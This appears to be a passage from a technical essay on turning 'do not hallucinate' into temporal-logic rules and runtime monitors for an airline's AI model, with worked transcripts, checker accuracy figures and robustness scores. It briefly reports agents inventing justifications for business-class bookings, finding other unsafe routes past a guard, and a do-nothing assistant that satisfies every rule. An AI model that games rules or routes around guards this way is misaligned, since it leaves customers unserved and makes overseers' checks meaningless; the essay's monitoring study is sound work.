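Singapore forbids passengers to consume gum, or attempt to, anywhere on railway premises. *RVLLM* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) writes this rule as `InRailway(x) ⇒ ¬ChewGum(x)` and attaches a plain description to each half, so that "attempts to consume" counts as chewing. A language model then reads a story in which Alex chews gum on a train and accidentally drops it on a stranger's shirt. The model marks both people as being on railway premises and Alex as chewing, and the violation follows by ordinary logic. Neither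 half of the rule mentions breaking a rule. Adding this check to various models raised the share of railway act violations they caught by between 15.7% and 50.2%. The rules in *RVLLM* have no temporal operators, but propositions can be chosen the same way for rules that do.

For the stranger, the model answers "unknown" to the question about chewing. LTL has no such value, so the specifier must represent it another way. Kekatos and colleagues list the confusion of "refuted" with "unsupported" among the field's open problems. Using two propositions, `sup(b)` and `con(b)`, avoids this confusion, because both are false when the pages neither support nor contradict b. The labeller also needs a default for cases where it is unsure. If doubtful cases count as support, the program misses violations, and if they count as no support, it raises more false alarms.

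Good propositions can still be too few. Alamdari and colleagues concede that it may be difficult to determine all the propositions that need labels. A half-truth such as the one about bereavement fares passes every formula if no proposition covers what it omits. (If a model translates the requirement from English, it may choose the propositions as well, with the same risk.)

### What counts as one step

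Five units of a conversation could serve as one step:

| Unit | Suits | Trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Rules on exact wording | Most tokens complete no claim |
| Sentence | Rules on what the assistant states | One sentence can mix supported and unsupported claims |
| Claim | Rules on each claim's source | Claims in the same sentence have no real order |
| Turn | Rules on what the customer reads at once | The order of events within the turn disappears |
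| Tool call | Rules on the order of actions | Statements to the customer disappear |

A token is the smallest piece of text that a language model produces, either a word or part of one. Suppose the assistant writes "Customers can claim refunds after the flight if a doctor signs the form." The text up to "flight" states claim b, but the full sentence does not, because it adds a condition. A labeller that works token by token must either mark b too early or wait for the full stop, in which case using the sentence as the step would work just as well.

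Sentences have their own problem, because a cited passage may support only part of a sentence. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) had people judge whether cited passages supported the sentences that cited them. In one part of the study, the judges chose "partial support" for 1,652 of 6,742 pairs, about a quarter. For those sentences, neither value of `sup` is right. The specifier can count partial support as none, but then an otherwise sound sentence fails because of one loose detail.

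Splitting sentences into claims removes this problem but can change their meaning. For example, a careless split of "Children under two fly free if they sit on an adult's lap" yields "Children under two fly free", which the assistant never claimed. Kekatos and colleagues found no accepted criterion for when a split preserves truth. They also report mixed evidence on whether splitting helps, because it adds noise as well as accuracy.

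Claims work well as units if each can be judged alone. In *TEMPO*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) train models to predict past events without using anything published after a cut-off date. The models list their evidence as separate claims, each with the date of its source, and a program compares each date with the cut-off. The order of the claims doesn't affect this check. When order matters, claims make poor steps, because in "The fare includes a bag and a seat" the bag comes first only in the wording. LTL allows several propositions to be true at one step, so it is better to treat the sentence as the step and the claims as propositions.

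The turn is a suitable unit of time for checking how one reply depends on earlier ones. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) describes a verifier that maps the claims in a conversation and what each depends on. At every turn, it checks whether a proposed reply rests on earlier commitments through claims still in good standing. When somebody retracts a claim, it identifies the claims that depended on it. Customers' messages can also support a reply, but the airline's list of sources omits them. If a customer writes "I bought the cheapest fare", that message supports the assistant's later statement "you have the cheapest fare", and no page on the website would. The specifier has to decide whether customers' messages count as sources.

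Tool calls are the easiest unit to label, because the log records them. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses them for rules on the order of an agent's actions. When the model is about to make a forbidden call, the system restricts what it can generate so that it makes a permitted call instead. They report that every run conformed to the rules. Tool calls alone are not enough for the airline, because the transcript would show only that two pages were opened and would omit claim b.

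The unit can reverse a verdict. Suppose the six steps of the transcript formed three turns, each answering one message from the customer:

| Turn | Steps it covers | True in this turn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 1 | `sup(a)`, `say(a)` |
| 1 | 2 and 3 | `say(b)`, `con(b)` |
| 2 | 4 and 5 | `seat`, `fix(b)` |

The conversation is the same, but two formulas change their values:

| Formula | Six steps | Three turns |
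|---|---|---|
| `G(con(b) → X fix(b))`: the correction comes at the next step after the contradiction | False | True |
| `G(say(b) → ¬O con(b))`: the assistant never states b once it has a page that contradicts b | True | False |

When each step is a turn, the assistant gets credit for an immediate correction, because its answer about seats is no longer a separate step. It also gets blamed for contradicting a page it had not yet opened, because O includes the present step and the claim and the page are in the same turn.

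Neither trace is wrong. Someone who asks for a correction "at the next step" may well mean the next message, since customers read whole messages. But the ban on contradicting a page depends on the order of steps within a turn. A sensible choice is the finest unit at which a labeller can still judge every proposition, which here means sentences and tool calls. An extra proposition can mark the last step of each turn, so the specifier can still set deadlines in turns.

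### From tool logs to support checks

A labeller for `open(r)` only has to look for an entry in the log. One for `hedge(b)` needs a list of phrases or a small classifier, and labelling `say(b)` and `sup(b)` requires a procedure with several stages.

At step 2 of the transcript, a model first extracts the claim "customers can claim refunds after the flight" from the assistant's sentence. It replaces words such as "this" or "they" with what they refer to, so the claim makes sense on its own. A program fetches the pages opened so far, here only the fare page. A support checker, usually another model, then decides whether the page supports the claim. The checker finds no support, so `sup(b)` stays false. When the assistant opens the refund page at step 3, the checker must also compare that page with the earlier claims, or it would miss the contradiction. With 200 claims and ten pages, this comes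 to 2,000 comparisons.

The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) sorts hallucination detection methods into five families, based on retrieval, uncertainty, embeddings, learning and self-consistency. Retrieval methods naturally match `sup(b)` because they compare the output with outside sources. One system in the survey marks each claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable, which corresponds to `sup(b)`, `con(b)` and neither. Methods that measure a model's uncertainty or resample its answers fit the interpretation of a hallucination as a guess.

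Some claims can be checked much more strictly. Kekatos and colleagues describe VeriFin, which compares financial claims with filed data and uses a logical solver for the arithmetic. It accepted none of 600 incorrect test claims, while the systems it was compared with accepted between 6 and 92. An airline already stores its fees, baggage limits and check-in times as data, so it could check claims about them against a database and use the language model only for the other claims.

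### How often support checkers are right

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tested 13 checkers on 1,749 examples from 14 existing datasets. Each example pairs a document with a statement, and the checker has to say whether the document supports the statement. About half of the statements are supported. The researchers scored each checker out of 100 using macro F1, which is the average of its F1 scores for the two labels, "supported" and "unsupported". The F1 score for a label combines how often the checker is right when it uses that label with the share of examples truly belonging to that label that it finds.

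The best result was 88.7, from OpenAI's o1 with nine worked examples in its instructions. If a checker made both kinds of error equally often, that score would mean about 11 wrong answers in 100. MiniCheck, a small model trained for this task, scored 81.2. It fell furthest behind on statements that took several steps of reasoning to check. On one dataset of such statements, it scored 59.3 and o1 scored 75.1. Refund questions often require several steps too, with the type of fare on one page and the deadline on another.

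These scores overstate how well the checkers would do on a live system, because the researchers removed the hardest cases and a live labeller has to deal with ambiguous ones too. Before the test, they discarded about 42% of the statements as ambiguous or impossible to check, such as "This is not considered overpopulation", where nobody can tell what "this" is. They then inspected by hand 344 examples where a model disagreed with the dataset's label and other models accepted its reasoning. The right answer was ambiguous in 159 of them, the dataset was wrong in 117, and the model was wrong in only 68. In one ambiguous case, a checker needed to know that the Red Devils are Manchester United. After the researchers corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous examples, the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 76.0 to 86.0.

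The exercise by Thakur and colleagues is closer to an assistant's everyday work. It used 45 systems that answered questions on 36 topics and cited a passage for each sentence where they could. Human judges and GPT-4o rated whether the passage gave the sentence full, partial or no support. In the 6,742 cases where the human judges worked without seeing GPT-4o's rating, the two ratings matched 56% of the time. Random ratings with the same frequencies would have matched about 34% of the time. On 14 other topics, the judges could see GPT-4o's rating first and agreement rose to 72%, but seeing the rating may have swayed them.

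GPT-4o chose "no support" 1,211 times and the human judges chose it 2,338 times, so a labeller like GPT-4o would miss many violations that a person would report. But the human judges may have been wrong. Another human judge reassessed 537 of the pairs and agreed more with GPT-4o (a Cohen's kappa of 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement) than with the original judges (0.07). Thakur and colleagues conclude that models can be a reliable alternative to human judges. Both figures are low, though, so "support" may also need a tighter definition before anybody can apply it consistently.

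Both studies used models from early 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better on the clear cases. More recent work still gives reason not to treat a model's labels as the truth. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the automatic judges agreed little with one another, and the step that selects answers for repair missed 203 answers in which people had marked a hallucination.

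Labelling is easier when the facts are concrete. Alamdari and colleagues measured how accurately six language models labelled propositions in three game-like worlds. In a simulated science laboratory, all six scored 98% or 99%. In a cooking game, five did about as well and the smallest scored 87%. In a puzzle about delivering packages by truck, all six, from a small Qwen model to Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored between 77% and 79%. When a much larger model does no better than a small one, the problem may be how the propositions describe the world, and rewriting them could help more than switching to a better model.

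### What small errors do to long conversations

An error rate that looks small for one claim can ruin the verdict on a conversation. `G` requires every step to pass, so one wrong label is enough for a false alarm. Suppose a conversation contains n claims, all of them sound, and the labeller wrongly marks each as unsupported with probability ε. If the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake on one claim makes a mistake on another no more or less likely, then

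P(at least one false alarm) = 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 1% and n = 200, this is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. (Zhang and Stadie use the same expression, (1 − ε)ⁿ, for the chance that every answer in a group is free of information from after the cut-off.) The table gives the chance of a false alarm for other values:

| Error rate per sound claim | 10 claims | 50 claims | 200 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
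| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99.9% |

To keep the share of 200-claim conversations with a false alarm below 5%, the labeller could wrongly flag only about one in 3,900 sound claims. No support checker in the studies above has an error rate close to that low.

Independence is a strong assumption. If the labeller misreads one badly written page, it may get every claim based on that page wrong, so errors cluster in a few conversations. In the extreme case, the labeller gets either all the claims in a conversation wrong or none, and a 1% error rate affects only 1% of conversations. Real labellers will fall somewhere between this extreme and independence, and a specifier can find out where by running the labeller on conversations that people have already checked.

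Single alarms are also unreliable. Suppose 2% of claims are unsupported, and the labeller detects 90% of those but also marks 5% of the sound ones. Among 1,000 claims, it catches 18 of the 20 unsupported ones and marks 49 of the 980 sound ones, so only 18 of its 67 alarms, or about 27%, are correct. This calculation requires the rates to hold on average, but does not require independence. The share of correct alarms falls as assistants make fewer unsupported claims. If 10% of claims were unsupported, two-thirds of the same labeller's alarms would be correct. Somebody then has to read the alarms, and quotable evidence helps with that. Seo and colleagues' annotators took about four minutes for each difficult example, and at that rate 67 alarms would take about four and a half hours.

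Raising an alarm only when two checkers agree that a claim is unsupported helps, but less than it would if their errors were independent. With independent errors, two labellers like the one above would both mark only 0.25% of sound claims and still catch 81% of unsupported ones, and about 87% of alarms would be right. But checkers tend to make the same mistakes. On the cleaned examples of Seo and colleagues, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same answer 85.3% of the time. If we treat their scores of about 85 and 86 as accuracies, independent errors would have produced agreement only about 75% of the time.

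Errors in the other direction become more likely as the assistant opens more pages. `O sup(b)` is true if any page opened so far supports b, so the checker can wrongly find support on each one. If it makes this mistake on 5% of pages, independently, and the assistant has opened ten, an unsupported claim passes about 40% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, since a page about pets is easy to rule out as support for a claim about refunds. The airline can avoid most of the problem by making the assistant name a page for each claim, as the systems in Thakur and colleagues' exercise had to do for each sentence. The checker then compares the claim with that page alone, and a claim without a named page counts as unsupported without a model having to judge it.

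## Writing the formulas for hallucination

Only the reading of "do not hallucinate" as a ban on unsupported claims lets us detect a violation from the transcript as soon as the assistant makes such a claim. The full requirement takes several formulas because the airline also wants the assistant to correct its mistakes and answer questions.

Most of these formulas have standard forms. Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett collected 555 specifications for hardware protocols, avionics, databases and other systems, and found that 511 (92%) matched one of eight patterns (*Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, 1999). Three of these patterns cover most of what the airline needs. The formulas below follow *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL* on the Specification Patterns project's website.

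| Pattern | Meaning | Formula | Number in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absence | P never happens | `G ¬P` | 85 |
| Precedence | P happens only if S has happened | `¬P W S` | 26 |
| Response | Whenever P happens, S follows | `G(P → F S)` | 245 |

The counts include versions that apply to only part of a run, such as "P never happens after Q". More than half of the sample came from the three researchers, their collaborators and their students, though response was also the most common pattern in the rest. The survey shows that engineers keep writing the same few kinds of rule, but not that patterns help people write them correctly. Dwyer and his co-authors acknowledge that their evidence for that came mainly from teaching.

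### Support before the statement

The rule that the assistant needs a source before it states b is a precedence rule. The first section gave two ways to write it:

- `G(say(b) → O sup(b))`
- `¬say(b) W sup(b)`

To see why the two versions agree at step 0, take a trace that satisfies the version with O. If the assistant never states b, `G ¬say(b)` is true, and so is the version with W. Otherwise, let i be the first step at which it states b. `O sup(b)` is true at i, so a supporting page appeared at some step j ≤ i, and the assistant had not stated b before j. Therefore `¬say(b) U sup(b)` is true at step 0, which implies the version with W.

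In a trace that satisfies the version with W, either the assistant never states b, or a supporting page appears at some step j and the assistant doesn't state b before j. In the second case, every statement of b comes at step j or later, where `O sup(b)` is true. So the two formulas are true of the same traces.

The version with O suits a monitor. *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard* (Danso, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) notes that formulas with only past operators capture the safety properties that a monitor can check. A program that has reached step 2 can already evaluate `say(b) → O sup(b)` there.

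The two versions agree only at step 0. At step 1 of the transcript, `G(say(a) → O sup(a))` is true because `O` covers earlier steps, including the one with the fare page. `¬say(a) W sup(a)` is false there because `W` covers only the current and later steps, and the assistant states a at step 1. Putting a `G` in front of the `W` version out of habit therefore makes it too strict. `G(¬say(a) W sup(a))` must hold at every step, so it requires a supporting page at the same step as each statement. The transcript fails it for claim a, even though the fare page supports that claim.

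Dwyer and colleagues' own LTL formula for precedence is stricter. For claim a it would be

`F say(a) → (¬say(a) U (sup(a) ∧ ¬say(a)))`

This formula requires the support to come at an earlier step than the statement. The six-step transcript passes, but it fails if each step is a whole turn, because the assistant opens the fare page and states a in the same turn. They suggest a variation for cases where the support and the statement may occur at the same step, and anyone who treats each turn as one step will need it.

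### W, not U

The first section showed that replacing W with U makes the assistant fail for not looking up pets when nobody asked about them. With the same mistake, an assistant also fails if it looks for a source, finds none and rightly stays silent. In this second invented transcript, a customer does ask about pets, and claim c is again that pets may travel in the cabin.

| Step | What happens | True at this step |
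|---|---|---|
| 0 | The customer asks whether pets may travel in the cabin (question q) | `ask(q)` |
| 1 | The assistant opens the only page that the website's search returns for q. It doesn't mention the cabin | `look(q)` |
| 2 | The assistant replies that it found no answer and gives a phone number | `dec(q)` |

The assistant never states c, so `¬say(c) W sup(c)` is true. `¬say(c) U sup(c)` is false, because `sup(c)` never becomes true.

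U adds the condition `F sup(c)`, so the rule not only bans unsupported statements but also requires the assistant to find support for c. If c is false and the airline's pages are accurate, the assistant cannot meet this requirement. A specification with one copy of the rule per claim may well cover both "pets may travel in the cabin" and "pets may not travel in the cabin", and with U a conversation passes only if the assistant finds a page supporting each.

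The same rule with W turns up in systems that control what agents do. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, built a program that checks an agent's tool calls against a company's manual before they go out. In their example, an agent that books business trips must check the distance before it books a train or a flight from x to y:

`¬(booked_train(x,y) ∨ booked_flight(x,y)) W checked_distance(x,y)`

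With U the agent would have to check the distance on every route, including those nobody wants to travel.

Some tools accept U (until) but not W (weak until). Specification Patterns lists three ways to rewrite W using U, one of which gives `F say(c) → (¬say(c) U sup(c))`. The condition `F say(c)` limits the requirement to conversations in which the assistant states c.

### Correction after a contradiction

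The rule `G(con(b) → F fix(b))` is a response rule with a flaw that the airline transcript doesn't expose. If the assistant opens the refund page before it says anything, learns that b is wrong and never states it, `con(b)` is still true, so the rule requires a correction of a claim the assistant never made. Replacing `con(b)` with `con(b) ∧ O say(b)` solves this but creates another problem. If the assistant corrects b at step 5 and then, at step 6, opens another page that contradicts b, `O say(b)` is still true, so the assistant has to correct b again.

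The operator S, "since", solves both problems. *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (2025) defines it as the mirror image of until. φ S ψ is true at a step if ψ was true at that step or an earlier one, and φ has been true at every step after that, including the present one. This gives a better trigger:

ref(b) = con(b) ∧ (¬fix(b) S say(b))

In words, a page that the assistant has just opened contradicts b, and the assistant has stated b without correcting it since. In the transcript, `ref(b)` is true at step 3 and nowhere else. It can start three different duties:

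- `G(ref(b) → F fix(b))`: the correction comes before the conversation ends.
- `G(ref(b) → X fix(b))`: the correction comes at the next step.
- `G(ref(b) → (¬act(b) U fix(b)))`: the correction comes, and until then the assistant does nothing that relies on b.

The new proposition `act(b)` marks actions that rely on b, such as selling a ticket to a customer who plans to claim the refund after flying. The transcript contains no such action, so it satisfies the third formula. It also satisfies the first, but it violates the second because step 4 is about seats. If the assistant had sold such a ticket at step 4, the transcript would have violated the third formula too, but it would still have satisfied the first.

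Dwyer and colleagues found both stricter forms in their survey. Eight specifications required the response in the next state, and 41 ruled out some event in between. The second form suits the airline better because it can allow a harmless answer about seats while ruling out a sale based on the wrong refund rule, which could cost somebody money.

The third formula needs U rather than W, because W would allow an assistant that had discovered its mistake never to disclose it, as long as it sold nothing. The formula covers only actions after the contradiction. To stop the assistant from acting on b before it has any source, the airline needs another precedence rule, `G(act(b) → O sup(b))`.

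Response and precedence rules don't pair events one to one, so one correction can satisfy the rule for three contradictions, and one page can support any number of statements. That suits claims but would be dangerous for approvals. If "no refund without a manager's approval" were written as a precedence rule, one approval would cover every later refund.

`ref(b)` covers a contradiction that comes after the statement. When the contradiction comes first, the airline can use an absence rule, `G(con(b) → G ¬say(b))`, which forbids the assistant from saying b once it opens a page that contradicts b. The ban on short flights in Anand and colleagues' example has the same form, since it forbids every later flight booking on a route once the distance is below 500 km.

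A permanent ban works for distances, which don't change, but web pages can contradict each other. Suppose the assistant first opens an outdated page that contradicts b and then the current page, which supports it. The absence rule still forbids the assistant to state b. The support rule has the opposite problem, because `O sup(b)` stays true even after a newer page has contradicted b. The formula `G(say(b) → (¬con(b) S sup(b)))` deals with both problems by following the page opened most recently. Liu and colleagues want every definition of hallucination to state a conflict policy of this kind. This one is crude, because the page an assistant opens last isn't always the most reliable.

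### Why the correction does not repair step 2

Each formula below starts with G, so it holds only if the condition after the G is true at all six steps of the airline transcript. Most entries are true only because the left side of the implication is false.

| Condition | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | With G in front |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `say(b) → O sup(b)` | true | true | **false** | true | true | true | Violated |
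| `con(b) → G ¬say(b)` | true | true | true | true | true | true | Satisfied |
| `ref(b) → F fix(b)` | true | true | true | true | true | true | Satisfied |
| `ref(b) → X fix(b)` | true | true | true | **false** | true | true | Violated |
| `ref(b) → (¬act(b) U fix(b))` | true | true | true | true | true | true | Satisfied |
| `say(b) → (O sup(b) ∨ F fix(b))` | true | true | true | true | true | true | Satisfied |

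The fourth condition is false at step 3, where the duty begins, but a program can report this only at step 4, when the correction is missing.

The correction at step 5 can't undo the violation at step 2, because O doesn't refer to later steps. Anand and colleagues represent such a violation as a move into a "sink", a state with no compliant continuation. A practical argument for being this strict is that a customer who closed the window after reading step 2 would never see the correction.

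The airline may still want to reward an assistant for correcting itself. One way, shown in the last row of the table, is to require that every statement of b either have support or receive a correction later. This rule is much weaker, because an assistant could make up anything and still comply by ending each conversation with a list of corrections. It also isn't a safety property, so nobody could report a violation at step 2.

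It is simpler to keep the support rule and the correction rule apart and report both results. The transcript breaks the first and keeps the second, which is a fair description of what the assistant did. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, combine such results into a score for each trace:

score = 1 − (total weight of the violated rules) / (total weight of all the rules)

If the support rule has weight 3 and the correction rule weight 1, the transcript scores 0.25. With the weights swapped, it scores 0.75. Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge that the logic doesn't supply the weights, so the airline would have to decide how much worse an invention is than a failure to correct it.

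### An assistant that says nothing

An assistant that replies to every message with "Please see our website" never states a claim, so `say(b)` is false throughout. `ref(b)` is also false, because it requires an earlier statement. The assistant therefore satisfies every formula in the table, even though it is useless.

Prohibitions always allow this, and so do response rules whose trigger the assistant can avoid. An assistant that states b without ever opening the refund page breaks the support rule but doesn't have to correct b, so the correction rule gives it a reason not to open the page.

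Anand and colleagues ran into this problem with their travel agent. The rules about distances would let an agent check the distance and then stop. The researchers found that some agents running without their program invented an urgent reason to book business class, and others never booked anything. So they added a duty, `F(booked_train_ok(x,y) ∨ booked_flight_ok(x,y))`, which requires a confirmed booking before the end. Their program blocks the agent from finishing until it meets this duty.

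Published results show why it helps to count finished tasks as well as broken rules. With Kamath and colleagues' system, agents kept every rule in all runs, but the agent based on Qwen3-32B completed only 53% of its tasks in a simulated shop, which was still about twice the 26% it completed without the system. In the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues recommend a "safe success rate", the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking a rule. In one study they cite, a guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. This was because the agents found other unsafe routes, not because they stayed silent. Dantas and colleagues warn that the finding comes from a single study and needs replication.

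For the airline, the natural duty is another response rule:

`G(ask(q) → F ans(q))`

This formula applies whenever the customer asks question q, and it requires an answer before the conversation ends. Checking it requires a trace that includes the customer's messages, as the trace about pets does. A booking system can confirm that a booking succeeded, but somebody has to judge whether a sentence answers a question. For example, "It depends on your fare" might or might not count as an answer. The airline also can't keep the conversation open as Anand and colleagues' program does, because customers can leave at any time.

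A bigger problem is that the duty applies to every question. In the conversation about pets, no page gives an answer. The assistant must either break the duty or make something up, which the support rule forbids. The usual repair is to limit the duty to questions that have an answer:

`G((ask(q) ∧ answerable(q)) → F ans(q))`

But `answerable` is about as vague as `hallucination`. If it means that a page the assistant has opened contains the answer, an assistant that opens no pages never has to answer. If it means that some page on the airline's website contains the answer, a labeller has to search the site for every question. If any source in the world counts, the assistant has to answer questions unrelated to the airline, such as what the weather is in Lisbon. Kekatos and colleagues report a similar gap in fact-checking, where they found no generally adopted language for specifying that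 a claim is verifiable.

The airline can get further by asking for effort. In the conversation about pets, `look(q)` means that the assistant opens every page the website's search returns for q, and `dec(q)` means that it tells the customer it found no answer. The duty then becomes

`G(ask(q) → F(ans(q) ∨ (dec(q) ∧ O look(q))))`

The assistant must either answer, or search and then admit that it found nothing. The conversation about pets satisfies this requirement, but the assistant that refers everybody to the website does not. Kekatos and colleagues propose a similar guarantee for fact-checkers, that the program considered every relevant document in a declared set of sources up to a given time. They think completeness over the whole web is the wrong target because nobody could establish it.

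An assistant could still look, find the answer and decline anyway. One more rule forbids this: `G(dec(q) → ¬O has(q))`, where `has(q)` means that a page the assistant opens answers q. The labeller must again judge what is answerable. If the page about pets read "Small animals can travel on most routes", people would disagree about whether it answers the customer. But the judgement is now smaller, because the labeller only has to compare one question with a few pages, and it can quote the passage behind its decision.

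### A separate source for every claim

Each rule about claims so far covers a single claim. The airline could write a copy for each of its fifty most common claims, as some engineers in Dwyer and colleagues' survey did. In one example, about servers that ask to be registered, the engineer repeated the formula for every server, according to the accompanying note. That works when somebody knows all the servers in advance. But the claims that matter most with an assistant are those it made up, which nobody thought to list.

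The formula needs to name each claim. Suppose instead that `say` means the assistant states some claim, `sup` means it opens a page that supports some claim, and the formula is `G(say → O sup)`. The airline transcript satisfies this formula even though the assistant invents a rule about refunds, because the fare page, which is about bags, makes `O sup` true from step 0 onwards. Anand and colleagues avoid the same mistake by tracking each route separately, so that checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago doesn't permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal.

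LTL without variables can't express that each claim has its own source when the list of claims is open. First-order LTL can, because it adds "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃):

`∀x G(say(x) → O sup(x))`

Here x stands for any claim. Elkoussy and Perez use a language of this kind for agents' tool calls. Their program collects the values that occur in a trace, puts each one in place of x and checks the resulting formulas. For the airline transcript, there is one formula for claim a, which is true, and one for claim b, which is false. Claims that the assistant never states can't break this rule, so the program can leave them out.

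For rules about single claims, the cost is modest. Five rules and 200 claims make 1,000 formulas, which a computer can check almost at once, though the labelling takes longer. Rules that compare claims are more expensive. To forbid the assistant to contradict itself, one could write

`∀x ∀y G((say(x) ∧ O say(y)) → ¬clash(x,y))`

A conversation with 200 claims contains 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs of claims, and a labeller has to judge each pair. Even if it wrongly reported a clash in one pair out of 1,000, it would raise about 20 false alarms in every such conversation.

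A program can always determine whether any trace could satisfy a set of LTL rules without variables, but no program can do this for every set of rules with unrestricted quantifiers, because first-order logic is undecidable. Designers therefore restrict what the rules can contain. Anand and colleagues use LTL for the order of tool calls and a separate solver for values such as the class of a ticket. Kamath and colleagues put order and values into the same rule. In their simulated shop, the agent may read an order only if it has already looked up the customer and that customer owns the order. Without the second condition, anyone who had given a valid e-mail address could see every customer's orders. Leaving out values can also mislead researchers. Anand and colleagues found that the checker for an existing benchmark, SOP-Bench, accepted some incorrect traces because it ignored the relevant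 values.

The order of the quantifiers matters as well. Let `backs(p,x)` mean that page p supports claim x. These two formulas look alike:

- `∀x G(say(x) → O ∃p (open(p) ∧ backs(p,x)))`
- `∃p ∀x G(say(x) → O (open(p) ∧ backs(p,x)))`

The first formula requires a supporting page for each claim, while the second requires a single page that supports everything the assistant states. An assistant that takes its baggage rules from one page and its seat rules from another would therefore fail the second. Neither formula covers claims that need two pages together, for example when one page gives the type of fare and another gives the deadline for that type. For those, the labeller should mark `sup(x)` as true at the step where the pages opened so far jointly support x.

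Quantifying over claims also makes rewordings a bigger problem. If the labeller treats a paraphrase of b as a new claim, g, then correcting b leaves g uncorrected, which violates the correction rule.

Elkoussy and Perez avoid this difficulty with a rule that quantifies over pieces of text, which a program can find without a language model. Every identifier, file path and number in the agent's final answer must also appear in something a tool returned. To test the rule, they had three models answer 160 questions about where a function or class is defined in 16 software projects. They then compared the rule's results on 1,917 traces with a language model's judgments of whether each trace supported the answer. They conclude that the rule can distinguish supported answers from unsupported recall. Their questions suited the rule, though, because a good answer consisted mostly of file names and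 identifiers.

For the airline, this rule would catch a fee that appears on no page. It would miss "check-in closes 24 hours before departure" if the page said that check-in *opens* 24 hours before, because the number matches. Claim b, that customers can claim refunds after the flight, contains no number or identifier to look up, so it automatically satisfies the rule.

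## Specifying confidence that rises and falls within an answer

In the formulas so far, a hedge is either present or absent. `hedge(b)` is true of both "customers can possibly claim refunds" and "customers can almost certainly claim refunds", although a customer would rely much more on the second. Confidence also changes within an answer, which may start with a sentence that the airline's pages support and continue with one that goes well beyond them. A rule about such changes needs a number for the confidence at each step and a logic that can compare numbers.

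Signal temporal logic (STL) is the usual choice. Maler and Nickovic (2004) introduced it in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*. Their later overview, *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, has an example from electronics in which a signal x must always stay between −6 and 6. After a trigger, x must also settle between −1 and 1 within 600 time units and remain there for at least 300.

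STL adds numerical predicates and time bounds on operators to LTL. The predicate `s ≥ 0.7` is true at the steps where the signal s is at least 0.7. `G[a,b] φ` means that φ is true at every step from a to b steps after the current one, and `F[a,b] φ` means that φ is true at one or more of those steps. In a circuit the bounds count units of time, and in a text they can count sentences. STL still allows ordinary propositions, so the airline can write its two-step limit on corrections as `G(con(b) → F[0,2] fix(b))`.

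### Robustness

With numbers in the formula, a program can work out how far a trace is from breaking a rule as well as whether it breaks it. This distance is the formula's *robustness*, written ρ. Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, give the standard definition, which starts from the predicates and works outwards:

| Formula | Robustness at step i |
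|---|---|
| `s ≥ c` | sᵢ − c |
| `s ≤ c` | c − sᵢ |
| ¬φ | −ρ(φ) |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) |
| `G[a,b] φ` | the minimum of ρ(φ) from step i+a to step i+b |
| `F[a,b] φ` | the maximum of ρ(φ) over the same steps |

The robustness of "always" is the minimum over the steps, because every step must satisfy the rule, and the robustness of "eventually" is the maximum, because one satisfying step is enough. An implication φ → ψ is the same as ¬φ ∨ ψ, so its robustness is the larger of −ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ).

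According to a theorem in *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019), the formula is true if its robustness is positive and false if it is negative. The verdict at zero depends on convention. Deshmukh and colleagues count zero as true, while *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) treats it as inconclusive.

### A refund answer in four sentences

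Suppose a customer asks the airline's assistant about a refund and gets a four-sentence answer. Let e be the confidence that each sentence expresses and g the strength of the evidence for it, both between 0 and 1. (These are signals, not the claims called e and g earlier.) The values are invented. Steps are numbered from 1, as in the research on confidence discussed below.

| Step | Sentence | e | g | e − g | 0.2 − (e − g) |
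|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Your ticket is almost certainly a Flex ticket." | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 2 | "Flex tickets almost certainly allow refunds." | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | "You will definitely get the full fare back." | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.40 | **−0.20** |
| 4 | "The money will very likely arrive within two weeks." | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The airline's rule is that expressed confidence may exceed the evidence by at most 0.2:

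`G(e − g ≤ 0.2)`

The last column gives the robustness of the predicate at each step. The minimum is −0.20, at step 3, so the answer breaks the rule there. Replacing "definitely" with wording that expresses confidence of 0.75 or below would fix the violation.

The mean of the last column is 0.05, so a program that averaged the steps would pass this answer. *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2015) warns that positive and negative margins can cancel out in an average, so a positive result does not prove that the formula is true. The faithfulness score discussed earlier has the same weakness.

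The minimum doesn't reflect how many sentences overshoot. If all four overshot by as much as the third, the robustness would still be −0.20, although the answer would be much worse. An airline that wants to rank bad answers could also count those sentences.

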